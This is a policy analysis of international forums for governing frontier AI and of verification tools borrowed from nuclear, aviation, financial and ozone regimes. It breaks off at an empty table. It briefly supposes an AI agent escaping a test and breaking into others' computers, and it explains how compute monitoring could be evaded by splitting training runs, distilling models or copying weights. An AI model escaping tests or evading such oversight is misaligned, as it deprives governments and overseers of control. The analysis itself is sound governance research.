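The AI summits began at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023. The European Union and 28 governments, including those of the United States and China, signed a declaration there recognising that frontier models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds they would set themselves.

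The Paris summit of February 2025 gave more attention to investment and public benefit than earlier summits had, and the United States and Britain refused to sign its statement. The New Delhi summit of February 2026 focused mainly on access and development. The United States and China both endorsed its declaration, which was easier for the main powers to accept because it contained less about restraint.

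Switzerland will host the next summit in Geneva in 2027. Because the summits have no charter and no permanent secretariat, the host has unusual control over the guest list, the agenda and the first draft. A ministry with a notification text could therefore get it onto the programme by persuading only the host government, though the host of the following summit could drop it just as easily.

Public institutes that test AI models cooperate more continuously. Ten members founded the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. In December 2025 they renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The British and American institutes had already dropped "safety" from their names.

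The members have run the same tests on the same models to find out where their methods give different results. The work is slow, but a shared testing standard depends on it. The network also has better access to developers than the other multilateral forums, because the British and American institutes have agreements with companies to examine models before release. Those agreements are voluntary, so a company that objects to a new testing standard could stop cooperating.

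China is not a member of the network. In 2025, several Chinese research institutions formed a counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association. The network could invite the association to a joint exercise without admitting China, but American officials might refuse to share methods that reveal a model's weaknesses.

### The G7, the OECD and the G20

In October 2023 the G7 adopted a code of conduct for companies that develop advanced AI, as part of its Hiroshima Process. The OECD then wrote a common questionnaire on how companies manage risks, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were among those that published answers in 2025. Outsiders can compare the answers from year to year, but they can't tell from them whether a company has left something out.

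The OECD would be a practical forum for reporting duties. It has a permanent staff, experience defining AI incidents, and the power under its founding convention to take decisions that bind its members. So far it has used non-binding recommendations on AI. A binding decision would need American agreement and would not cover China.

Both powers belong to the G20, whose leaders endorsed AI principles in 2019 that drew on the OECD's. Britain holds the presidency in 2027, which lets it call meetings, circulate drafts and invite guests. Andy Burnham wants to use the presidency to form his regulatory coalition. A host can even leave out a member. In November 2025, Washington said it would not invite South Africa to the 2026 summit.

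A presidency cannot override a member's objection, however. If Britain wants the whole G20 to adopt a text, the United States and China can each strike out whatever they dislike. If it settles for a smaller coalition, the G20 is a convenient place to recruit members, but the coalition will have to adopt its rules elsewhere. Britain has not had to choose yet, but the two plans require different drafts. A text for the whole G20 might cover little more than the exchange of incident reports, while a coalition could ask for tests before release.

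### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation with 46 members, separate from the European Union. Its members negotiated an AI treaty with eleven other states, including the United States, Canada and Japan, and opened it for signature in September 2024. The text, printed in the Council of the EU's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2024), is addressed to Council of Europe members and "the other signatories". The treaty needs five ratifications to enter into force, including three from Council of Europe members.

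This treaty has serious gaps for incident notification or model testing. It applies fully to public authorities and to companies acting for them, but each party may choose how to deal with risks from other companies. It excludes national defence and lets governments exempt activities that protect national security. It also mostly excludes research on systems that are not yet available for use, unless the testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. That exception might cover an agent that escaped a test and broke into someone else's computers, but probably not a dangerous training run that stayed inside the laboratory.

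Parties to the convention could add a protocol on frontier models instead of negotiating a new treaty. The United States signed the convention under President Biden, but the current administration's opposition to international regulation makes ratification unlikely. In June 2025 the European Commission proposed that the European Union conclude the treaty, and its *Annexes to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025) contains the details. China took no part in the negotiations and could join only by invitation, with the existing parties' consent.

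### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025, and 29 governments signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) reported that UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the ceremony. The agreement creates an independent intergovernmental organisation headquartered in Shanghai, according to *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Its stated aims include international cooperation and AI that is "beneficial, safe and fair".

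The first signatories included Russia, Brazil, South Africa, Indonesia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan, Malaysia and Serbia, according to the full list from the Russian news agency RIA Novosti. Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) records eight more signatures on 30 and 31 July, by Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam. By 12 August there were 38 founding states, according to the Chinese foreign minister, Wang Yi.

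#### Votes, staff and money

Russia's foreign ministry has published the agreement, and Anna Sytnik summarised its terms in her Kommersant column. Any state may join. Each member has one vote on the organisation's council, which seeks consensus but can decide by a two-thirds majority if that fails. The organisation may deal only with civilian uses of AI.

If all 38 signatories ratified and voted, 26 votes would carry a decision and 13 would block it. China founded the organisation but would have one vote and no veto, so on paper the other members could outvote it. At least 13 of the signatories are African, so they could block a proposal if they voted together, as African governments did in the tax negotiations.

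Sytnik doubts that equal votes will give members equal influence over how decisions are prepared. The secretariat will work in Shanghai, and the Chinese government is the depositary, so it keeps the agreement and records who has joined. Members must consider regional balance when choosing the council's chair and the staff, but there is no fixed rotation. The organisation intends to help coordinate rules and technical standards, but it has no permanent body of independent experts. Members must settle disputes by consultation, with no compulsory arbitration.

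Members will pay annual contributions. With the council's approval, the organisation can also accept money from governments, companies and individuals, and earn income from joint projects. Sytnik found no limit on one donor's share, no compulsory public register of donations and no separate procedure for conflicts of interest. A Chinese AI company could therefore become a large donor to a body that discusses standards for its own products.

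#### Whether the agreement is in force

China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November 2026, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). Beijing Daily printed the decision, a single sentence with no reservation and no date for entry into force. China was the first of the 38 to approve it, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026). Russia's government accepted the agreement later that month and instructed its foreign ministry to notify China, the Russian broadcaster Vesti reported on 18 November.

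It is unclear whether the agreement has taken effect. The Russian business site Klerk.ru reports that it enters into force on 26 November 2026, but gives the same date for the Russian decree that accepted it, so the site may have confused the two. Whether the agreement is in force depends on how many approvals it requires and how many governments have sent theirs to Beijing. A ministry considering joining should ask the depositary for both numbers. Until it has them, it should treat WAICO as an organisation that governments have agreed to create but that may not yet be able to make decisions.

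#### What WAICO could do about frontier AI

The organisation's stated functions include making technical standards more consistent, helping AI systems work together and supporting open-source development, according to Interfax. China has also offered developing countries 5,000 training places and promised to give thirty countries a weather-warning system. A member that stayed away would lose some of these benefits, but none of them requires a developer to test a model or report an incident.

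WAICO could still matter for open-weight models because China, its most powerful member, has jurisdiction over their Chinese developers. If WAICO's council recommended that developers test a model for dangerous biological knowledge before publishing the weights, and China wrote that recommendation into domestic law, the rule would apply to companies that a European club cannot easily regulate. The outcome would depend on Beijing, which can already impose the same test without WAICO.

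American developers are outside Waico's reach. *The real purpose of Waico, China's AI club*, an opinion column in *The Business Times*, argues that the organisation doesn't need formal authority to influence how the world uses AI. That is plausible for spreading Chinese standards and products in member countries, but not for limiting the most capable models.

### The US–China dialogue

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent focused on the incident channel in talks with Chinese officials the weekend before the September 2026 summit, according to Berkowitz. The White House fact sheet on the summit did not define what would trigger use of the channel. It defined the dialogue's subject broadly, as the "risks and benefits" of what the administration calls super intelligence.

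The two governments have jurisdiction over nearly all frontier developers, so an agreement between them could change what the companies do without any other state's consent. No other forum has both advantages. But the dialogue has no charter, no staff of its own and no duty to publish, and it could lapse if relations worsened or either leader lost interest.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November, around the Asia-Pacific summit. Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. The US government broadcaster VOA reported that no written statement after the talks included this understanding.

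Because nobody wrote down the reported understanding, neither government can hold the other to a particular reading of it. The understanding does not distinguish among different kinds of human involvement. One officer might approve an AI system's list of 200 targets in ten minutes, perhaps checking almost nothing. Another might examine each target separately, and a third might only be able to switch the system off. The word "military" is also open to dispute, since an intelligence agency might run a cyber operation against a power grid.

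In an earlier understanding, reached in Lima in November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their published accounts of the meeting. The Shenzhen understanding covers far more decisions, but "involved" is a weaker standard than "control". Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that he agreed with the two leaders' concern because commanders under pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations. He wants clear limits on which decisions must stay with humans, and concrete studies of how an AI error could start or prolong a war.

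Other governments gain little from this channel as it stands, because it does not commit either power to warn anyone else. They could ask for copies of warnings that concern them or, if they can learn the channel's format, use it in their own agreements.

### A coding of fifteen institutions

Guey and colleagues compared WAICO with fourteen other AI institutions and instruments in June 2026, a month before governments signed the agreement. They scored how strongly each founding text emphasised certain principles, at 0, 0.5 or 1, and combined five of the scores in an index:

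orientation = (sovereignty + development + openness) − (rights + safety)

A text with full marks for sovereignty and development, half marks for openness and safety, and none for rights would score 2.5 − 0.5, or +2. The researchers also scored each body's membership from 0 (a closed club) to 1 (open to every state). Development has a separate score from 0 to 2. The last column gives their five-point score for formal structure.

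| Institution or instrument | Orientation | Breadth of membership | Development | Formal structure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WAICO, as proposed | +2.0 | 1.00 | 2 | 1 |
| UN Global Dialogue and scientific panel | 0.0 | 1.00 | 2 | 3 |
| Seoul summit | −0.5 | 0.55 | 1 | 2 |
| Bletchley summit | −1.0 | 0.60 | 0 | 2 |
| OECD principles | −1.0 | 0.50 | 0 | 4 |
| Network of AI institutes | −1.0 | 0.25 | 0 | 3 |
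| G7 Hiroshima Process | −1.5 | 0.30 | 0 | 3 |
| Council of Europe convention | −1.5 | 0.40 | 0 | 4 |

The remaining cases include the EU's AI Act, which scored −2, and a statement by the BRICS group of emerging economies, which scored +2. Of the fifteen cases, only WAICO and a 2023 Chinese declaration combined universal membership with a clear lean towards sovereignty and development. UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics has universal membership and scored +1, but the researchers place it near the centre because it also rests on human rights.

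The index is flawed because three principles add to the score and only two subtract from it. A text that gave full weight to all five would score +1 instead of 0, so UNESCO's borderline +1 may reflect a text that emphasises nearly everything. This flaw is too small to explain the 3.5-point difference between WAICO and the G7 on a scale that runs from −2 to +3.

The scores also depend on the judgement of the people who gave them. Guey and colleagues did not test whether independent coders would reach the same scores, though they released the data so that others could. They chose the fifteen cases from more than a hundred bodies to represent the main blocs. They scored WAICO from a founding announcement, which can be broad and generous, but scored several of its rivals from legal texts that governments had negotiated for years.

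WAICO's score for formal structure is out of date now that its agreement has been signed. It has a charter, voting rules, a defined set of signatories and provision for a secretariat, so it would score 4, or 5 if annual contributions count as a budget. That would put it level with or above the OECD on formal structure, though WAICO has hardly had time to do anything yet.

The researchers predicted that mostly developing countries would join, that there would be no political condition for entry, and that few members would also belong to the Global Partnership on AI, a group founded by mostly rich democracies and now part of the OECD. All three predictions have held so far. No G7 or EU state has signed, any state may join, and Brazil, Senegal and Serbia appear to be the only signatories that also belong to the partnership.

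These predictions were fairly safe, however, because they would also have come true if governments had cared little about the principles in the founding texts and had signed mainly to please China or to obtain training and equipment. A better test would be whether members vote together on AI elsewhere, or adopt WAICO's standards when a competing standard is available.

Guey and colleagues considered three roles for WAICO: a competitor to Western clubs, a complement to the UN, and a coordinator for developing countries. They thought the last fitted best and called it "a caucus with an address". The two-thirds rule and the work on standards could make WAICO more than a caucus, because a caucus needs neither. The coding cannot show how useful WAICO would be to a ministry concerned with frontier AI, because none of its variables measures whether a body's members can control a frontier developer.

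### The case each side makes for its forums

The American government begins its case with AI's benefits. At the Asia-Pacific summit, Trump called the technology "almost completely good", with "some bad elements" that need watching, and opposed rules that would "destroy the tremendous potential of this technology", according to VOA. In this view, each country should regulate its own companies, and a UN process would give a say over American firms to governments that neither build frontier models nor lose out if those models are slowed down. American diplomats said the UN's scientific panel exceeded the organisation's mandate. Direct talks with China fit this position because Washington can negotiate about a specific danger without accepting a general regulator. It prefers to work with other partners in groups it leads, such as Pax Silica.

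Chinese officials describe the problem as unequal access and unequal influence. China presented WAICO as a response to developing countries' call to close what its state broadcaster, CGTN (2026), calls the "digital and intelligent divide". The day after the signing, Xi called for a "just and equitable" system of global governance and warned against "overstretching the national security concept", which The Business Times column interprets as a rebuke of American policy. China says that the UN should remain the main venue and that a state should not have to share another's political values to take part. The argument also serves Chinese interests, since it is easier to sell Chinese technology to governments that reject the security case for American export controls.

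European governments start from the rights of people affected by AI. They argue that companies can abandon voluntary promises when competition increases, so basic protections should be set in law based on human rights, democracy and independent oversight. The EU adds that its AI Act gives developers one set of rules for a large market. For these reasons, Europeans put effort into a Council of Europe treaty that non-European democracies can join. They also defend the UN dialogue as the place where everyone can be heard. Critics in Washington object that Europe is regulating AI companies after failing to produce its own.

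Many developing countries want computing power, training and models in their own languages as well as a vote. Kazakhstan explained its decision to join WAICO as a way to learn from other countries' experience, build its own capacity and narrow the technology gap, according to the legal news site Zakon.kz. Sytnik argues more sharply for a separate organisation, on the grounds that the UN gives 193 states a platform for common principles but does not distribute chips, cloud capacity or rights to use models. On this view, if countries that already have all three write the safety rules, everyone else could remain dependent on those countries.

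These governments have responded differently to WAICO. Only seven of the eleven BRICS members signed its agreement; India, Egypt, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates did not. India itself wants to speak for the developing world, as it did when it hosted the New Delhi summit. Sytnik thinks India might join if WAICO gave members real influence over decisions. Bangladesh chose to be an observer, and Singapore was still considering its invitation when she wrote.

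Kenya has done more than most countries to keep its options open. It helped found the network of AI institutes, signed the WAICO agreement in July 2026, and in September supported the call for control of frontier models. It can therefore learn how British and American institutes test models and how China proposes to spread them. A ministry looking for a co-sponsor acceptable to both sides could reasonably approach Kenya first.

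## Which features of other regimes carry over to frontier AI

No forum open to frontier AI employs inspectors or audits the governments that supervise developers. International bodies in other fields do both, and people who propose AI institutions often borrow from them. A borrowed procedure helps only if the conditions that made it work in its own field also hold for frontier AI. A ministry should assess each procedure separately, because an organisation that is a poor model overall may still have a procedure worth copying.

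### What became of the proposals for an AI agency

In May 2023 OpenAI's founders wrote that the world would probably need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. International Business Times' *OpenAI's Altman Wants International Body Akin To Nuclear Watchdog IAEA* quotes them as wanting an authority that could "inspect systems, require audits, test for compliance with safety standards". The authority would cover only projects above a threshold of capability or computing power. Quartz's *OpenAI sees the IAEA as the future model for regulating AI* adds that OpenAI wanted to leave other questions, such as what an AI system may say, to individual countries. Others proposed bodies modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change or the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO).

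The search for a single institution had faded within a year, according to the Carnegie Endowment, because the problems and the governments involved were too varied. In December 2023 a UN advisory body assumed that there would be several institutions, and its final report in September 2024 did not recommend an agency for the time being. That same month, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) set out a detailed proposal for an international agency that would check how each country regulated frontier developers. Only countries that passed could import the most advanced chips. Belfield expected this to take years or decades. Governments instead created the UN's scientific panel and annual dialogue, neither of which can carry out inspections.

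Altman repeated his call for an IAEA-style body at the New Delhi summit, according to Japan Today's *OpenAI's Altman says world 'urgently' needs AI regulation* (2026). In October he described three proposals to his staff, according to The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI*. The News International's *Sam Altman outlines 3 AI endgames, including one company dominating all rivals* reports that he prefers an IAEA-style body to a merged international project or domination by one company. Constantin's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reported on 30 November that Altman and Brockman want AI companies to agree on such limits, with safeguards in place before each increase. Someone would still have to check whether the companies kept to the limits.

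### How the IAEA accounts for nuclear material

A state that joins the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons signs a safeguards agreement with the IAEA and declares its nuclear material. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, describes the inventory that each facility submits, which lists the type, quantity, form and location of its material. Inspectors visit to count and measure the material, and they use seals and cameras to detect anyone moving it between visits. The agency then draws up a balance:

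unaccounted-for material = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

If a plant starts the year with 100 kilograms of plutonium, receives 20, ships 15 and has 104 left, one kilogram is missing. The gap might come from measurement error or residue in the pipes. The International Atomic Energy Agency's threshold is 8 kilograms, roughly enough for a state to make a bomb, so one missing kilogram needs explaining but does not prove that anyone is building a weapon.

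The IAEA also compares each state's reports with the agency's inspection results and with outside information such as trade data, scientific articles and news, so a government that wants to cheat has to make all of these agree.

Nuclear inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) work because plutonium and enriched uranium are hard to make, instruments can measure them, and a bomb needs a known minimum amount. The inspected states also consented, partly in return for access to civilian nuclear technology. Even so, Iraq ran a secret weapons programme before 1991 while inspectors were visiting its declared sites. North Korea left the agency in 1994 and tested a bomb in 2006. The IAEA cannot punish a state that cheats, so it refers serious cases to the UN Security Council.

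### What could take the place of nuclear material

An AI inspector would need something to count, and most researchers suggest computing power. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) gives the usual reasons: large training runs need buildings and a great deal of electricity, governments can restrict the sale of advanced chips, and anyone with the right records can count the calculations.

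An agency could track chips, data centre capacity, or large training runs. Chips are the easiest to track because few companies make them and a register could give each one a number. But a chip's location does not show what it is being used for. Training runs are much closer to what governments worry about, but they are also much harder to observe.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper, explain how an inspector could get from chips to training runs. Organisations that own or use thousands of AI chips would confidentially declare their clusters and what they used them for. The inspector would then have to establish that:

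1. the declared work is what the chips really did;
2. that work followed the rules;
3. the declared clusters did no other large-scale work;
4. no large clusters were left out of the declaration.

A well-informed cheat will break the rules where the checks are weakest. If the four checks have a 90, 80, 90 and 20 per cent chance of detecting a violation, the chance of catching that cheat is only about 20 per cent.

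Checking for undeclared work in a known cluster is the closest parallel to the nuclear balance. Take an invented cluster of 10,000 chips, each able to perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, which runs for 90 days. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so suppose they achieve 40 per cent of their maximum:

10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 7.8 million seconds × 0.4 ≈ 3.1 × 10²⁵ operations

If the company declares 2.9 × 10²⁵ operations, the gap is 0.2 × 10²⁵. But if the chips achieved 50 per cent, they performed 3.9 × 10²⁵ operations and the gap is 1.0 × 10²⁵, the amount of training above which the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. An inspector who can't tell 40 per cent from 50 could therefore miss an entire training run of that size. Baker and colleagues list estimating this percentage among the unsolved research problems.

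### Where the comparison with nuclear material fails

The minimum amount of plutonium for a bomb changes little from year to year, but the computing power needed for a given AI capability keeps falling. Developers can also improve a finished model by fine-tuning it, which typically takes less than 1 per cent of the original computing power. In distillation, a developer trains a large "teacher" model and uses its answers to train a smaller one. Ansari cites research showing that a company could keep the teacher private and sell only the smaller model, which falls below the computing-power threshold. A rule that covers only released models, rather than every training run, would miss the teacher.

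Baker and colleagues conclude that governments probably cannot hold back a particular capability indefinitely. They see verification as a way to monitor the newest systems, so that governments have time to prepare defences before others can build similar ones.

A stolen kilogram of plutonium leaves a gap in the material balance, but someone can steal a model's weights by copying them, which leaves the original in place. The weights of the largest models can take up terabytes, which may make a theft easier to notice while it is happening. Afterwards, a register of chips would be of little help in finding the copy.

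Private companies do most frontier development, and they can choose where to do it. According to a calculation Ansari describes, a developer could have divided the training of BLOOM, an open model released in 2022, into 58 jobs of 10²² operations and spread them over several cloud providers. Each provider would have seen only a small customer. Start-ups have already trained models with up to 10 billion parameters using machines on different continents, although it is unclear whether this method can keep up with the frontier.

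Commercial secrets also make inspection more sensitive for AI than for nuclear material. Inspectors can weigh plutonium without learning how to design a bomb, but to check how a company trained a model, they may need its weights, data and code, which are the company's most valuable assets.

### Whether anyone can verify a rule on frontier AI

According to CADE's *Toward trust and oversight in advanced AI*, the UN Secretary-General's scientific advisers define AI verification as the ability to confirm independently how developers trained a system, what it can do and whether they tested it properly. How much of this can be confirmed depends on the rule and on who might try to break it.

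Outsiders can already check some claims about a single model. Some newer chips offer confidential computing, in which the hardware runs an agreed program on encrypted data and releases only the result. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) describes a trial by Anthropic, the UK's AI Security Institute and the non-profit OpenMined. The participants inspected the code, then ran it on data that each kept private from the others. Harack thinks this method could be used at scale today for commercial models, but he would not rely on it for state secrets if the United States or China tried hard to break it.

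For those cases Harack suggests a data centre under joint control. The developer's machines would produce a cryptographic fingerprint of their work without revealing the work. The joint centre would later use the fingerprint to confirm that the developer had brought the real data, and then run the tests. He expects a complete system to take a few years of research, engineering and policymaking.

Ordinary cloud services are some way behind the trial. *Beyond Training* (2026) found that neither Google's nor Amazon's main AI service lets customers use the hardware to confirm which model produced an answer, and that OpenAI and Anthropic do not document such a feature. Providers could probably adapt their existing equipment if a regulator gave them two or three years.

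Proving that a company did no undeclared work is much harder. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that would capture the data entering and leaving a cluster, so that an inspector could later compare the traffic with the declared work. The design is still only schematic.

Baker and colleagues would combine six largely separate sources of evidence: security features inside chips, taps on the network between them, sensors that measure things such as power use, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. The last three need little new technology, but their value depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are to the employer or government behind it. It will probably remain possible to evade the technical sources until researchers make substantial progress.

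Ansari rated twenty hardware measures for readiness. Those available now, such as cloud providers' records and monitoring of power use, mostly suit a government supervising its own companies. A treaty would also need meters inside chips and cryptographic proof of how a developer trained a model, which both still need research. He cites an estimate that chip-based measures would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely. A programme that began in December 2026 would therefore finish between mid-2032 and late 2034. By then, chip manufacturing may have spread to countries that refuse to build the measures in.

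Governments could verify some limits on AI sooner by letting inspectors into data centres. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) argues that physical inspections can often substitute for missing technology. The difficulty then becomes political rather than technical. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) recognises that governments are reluctant to accept a limit they cannot check. They also have little reason to pay for checks on a limit that nobody has accepted. One way to break this deadlock is to try out checks on less sensitive rules, which companies and institutes can do before any treaty exists.

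Even a perfect inspection may prove only that a company ran the required test, without showing whether passing it means much. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) says governments need to know what models can do, as well as where chips are and how developers use them. But *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reports that researchers still consider model evaluation an immature science, and the British institute has said that its tests cannot certify a system as safe.

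An incident channel needs far less verification. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) notes that the US–China arrangement has no means of verification or enforcement. It compares the arrangement to the voluntary confidence-building measures of the Cold War, which made accidental escalation less likely by improving communication. However, the US–China channel was not yet operating in mid-November, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026).

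A ministry can reasonably propose a rule requiring companies to run an agreed test on a named commercial model and expect to find out whether they did, but it cannot expect to detect a training run that a major power is determined to hide.

### Authors who reject the nuclear comparison

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn called nuclear non-proliferation "the wrong framework for AI governance" in the title of an essay for AI Frontiers. Krawec says critics usually cite broad differences in the technology, how enforceable the rules would be, and the role of states. She replies that these differences do not rule out individual tools, and examines 24 that the IAEA uses.

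Some IAEA tools do not involve radioactivity, such as its database of news, company announcements and scientific papers, which its analysts check and label. Independent researchers could build a similar database for AI without permission from any government or developer, and Krawec rates this as highly feasible. She rates voluntary reporting by companies beyond what the law requires as moderately feasible. She gives a compulsory inventory of the hardware in each data centre a low rating because no central body has the power to demand it.

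Krawec's reply refutes the claim that AI governance can learn nothing from the IAEA. But her ratings also support the critics, since she rates the tool closest to nuclear accounting as the least feasible of the three she examines in detail.

Milton Mueller, a scholar of internet governance, makes the more radical objection that AI computing is just distributed computing, so governing it would require control over computing infrastructure in general. Ansari considers this the strongest sceptical position and accepts that large training runs could become physically undetectable within a decade if distributed training keeps improving. He proposes starting on the necessary hardware soon, while a few manufacturers still make nearly all the most advanced chips and governments can press them to build the measures in.

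### Export rules of the Nuclear Suppliers Group

In 1974 India tested a nuclear device made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. The main exporters of nuclear technology then formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which now has 48 members. They agree by consensus on lists of sensitive goods and on conditions for selling them, and each government applies the rules through its own export law. For the most sensitive goods, the buyer's country must normally have all its nuclear activities under IAEA safeguards. A member that refuses a sale can tell the others, so that the buyer doesn't get the same goods elsewhere.

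The arrangement needs a small number of suppliers willing to lose some sales, and AI has an advantage here. Belfield counts only one to three companies at many stages of the AI supply chain, compared with 6 to 59 manufacturers worldwide for each of the group's dual-use goods.

The nuclear exporters could also make sales conditional on safeguards, because the IAEA could confirm whether a buyer was under them. No body certifies that a country supervises its AI developers properly. Chip exporters could rely on national promises for now, but they would have to judge those promises themselves and might be more lenient with friendly buyers. Even the nuclear group did this in 2008, when it exempted India from the safeguards condition after pressure from the United States.

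The nearest AI equivalent is a November 2026 declaration by the United States and nine partners, including Britain, Japan, South Korea and India. VOA reports that the signatories will work together to stop the theft and smuggling of sensitive AI technology. The Netherlands and Taiwan, which dominate important stages of chip production, did not sign. The declaration protects the supply chain but does not require buyers to make their AI safer. China's foreign ministry responded that it opposed closed and exclusive groups in AI.

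### Audits of governments: aviation and money laundering

ICAO sets common standards for aircraft, pilots, airports and air traffic control. Its council of 36 states adopts a standard by a two-thirds vote, and the standard takes effect unless a majority of the 193 members disapprove. A government that cannot comply must report how its rules differ. Since 1999 ICAO has also audited whether governments can supervise their aviation industries, for example by checking their laws, inspectors and licensing procedures.

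ICAO's safety audits matter because an airline needs permission to fly to another country. In 2015 ICAO published a serious safety concern about Thailand, and later that year the United States barred Thai airlines from adding US services. Even a small country controls its own airspace, so most governments can offer access to theirs and risk losing access to others'.

Unlike aircraft, frontier AI models don't have to land in a country to be used there. A government can block a foreign model, but people may run copies of it anyway, and the country's own companies may depend on it. Most countries also lack an AI regulator with powers like those of an aviation authority. A review could still be useful among the few countries that have public testing institutes. Experts from one institute could examine another's staff, access to models and independence from developers, and publish what they find.

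In aviation, governments rely heavily on the safety certificate that an aircraft maker gets in its home country, and they should be more careful about copying this practice for frontier AI. The US regulator certified Boeing's 737 MAX after leaving much of the checking to the company, and other countries accepted the certificate. Two of the planes crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Companies also carry out most tests of frontier AI, so a country that accepts a foreign certificate needs to know who did the testing.

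The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 founded in 1989, applies similar pressure without a treaty. It issues recommendations against money laundering, terrorist financing and the financing of weapons of mass destruction. Experts from other governments review each country's laws and how well those laws work, and the FATF or a regional partner publishes the report. The FATF may put a country with serious weaknesses on a public "grey list" until the country carries out an agreed plan. It also keeps a separate list of a few countries, including North Korea and Iran, against which it calls for tougher measures.

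Much of the grey list's force comes from banks, which check transactions with listed countries more closely or avoid them. Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold of the International Monetary Fund estimated in 2021 that listing reduced capital inflows by an average of 7.6 per cent of a country's GDP.

Cloud companies could take on some of the banks' role by checking who rents large amounts of computing power and reporting suspicious customers. Governments could review one another's rules. Ansari calls these identity checks feasible in the near term. But a developer with its own data centres, such as Google, does not need to rent from a cloud company. Customers can also divide a job among cloud providers, much as criminals split a payment to stay below a reporting limit, so providers would have to share information.

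Public lists would be hard to use against the states that matter most in frontier AI. A 2016 review by the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) found that the United States failed to meet the standard on identifying the real owners of companies, yet the FATF never put it on its public grey list. Listing does the most harm to countries that need access to American banks. The United States and China control much of what others want in frontier AI, and nobody has comparable leverage over them.

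### Trade measures and adjustments under the Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer. It forbids members to trade those chemicals with countries outside the agreement, and the ban later extended to some products that contain them, such as refrigerators. A country that stayed out could keep making the chemicals but lost many of its customers. This removed much of the advantage of leaving the cuts to others, and every UN member eventually joined.

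The ban worked because early members made up much of the market, customs officers could identify the goods, and industry was developing substitutes. A fund also helped poorer countries pay for the change. The members of an AI agreement without the United States and China would not make up much of the market. If they refused to trade with outsiders, they would cut themselves off from nearly all the leading models.

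The Protocol's method for changing its limits is easier to copy. Adding a new chemical requires an amendment that each state ratifies. But members can tighten the limit on a chemical already covered by adopting an adjustment, which binds all of them six months after formal notice, with no new ratification. They must first try for consensus. If that fails, a two-thirds majority can decide, if it includes most of the developing countries and most of the others. In practice, members have always reached consensus.

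AI governance needs rules that can be adjusted within months. Ansari reports that the computing power used to train frontier systems has doubled about every six months. At that rate, it would grow 64-fold during a three-year ratification, and a threshold intended for the largest models would by then also cover many that were far from the frontier. If an adjustment took six months, computing power would only double in that time. Scholefield and colleagues describe one proposal to review a treaty's threshold at least once a year, and advice from other researchers to revise thresholds every couple of months.

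Governments will accept automatic changes only if they trust the voting rule. The original 1987 text of the Montreal Protocol required support from states that accounted for at least half of the members' consumption of the chemicals. If an AI treaty with universal membership instead required support from states with half of the world's computing power, the United States could block any adjustment alone, based on 2025 shares. The United States might therefore accept the clause, but China might reject it unless it had a similar protection. States that already agree on a rule could adopt an adjustment clause today, as the EU did when it let the European Commission update the threshold in the AI Act.

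### Government approval of climate assessments

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change assesses published studies rather than doing its own research. Governments nominate scientists, and the panel selects authors from among them to write the assessment. Experts comment on the first draft, and both experts and governments comment on the second. Government delegates must then agree on every sentence of the short summary for policymakers. The authors attend and can reject wording that contradicts the full report.

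Governments approve the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's summaries for policymakers line by line. This gives them a shared set of findings, which makes it harder for a delegation to dispute the basic facts in later negotiations. But a full assessment takes between five and seven years, and governments sometimes remove content during approval. In 2014, delegates removed several figures that grouped countries' emissions by income, because some governments feared the effect on climate talks.

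The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) could rely on a large body of published research and on measurements that many countries could repeat. Much of the evidence on frontier AI belongs to the companies, and a report that took six years would describe systems no longer in use. Short, frequent reports by independent experts suit the subject better, and the UN's scientific panel on AI already works this way. Governments could still follow one part of the IPCC's procedure and approve a few definitions line by line, such as what counts as an AI incident. Definitions change more slowly than lists of what models can do, and negotiators would need governments to accept them anyway.

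### Features sorted by what they need

| Group | Feature | How it could apply to frontier AI | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
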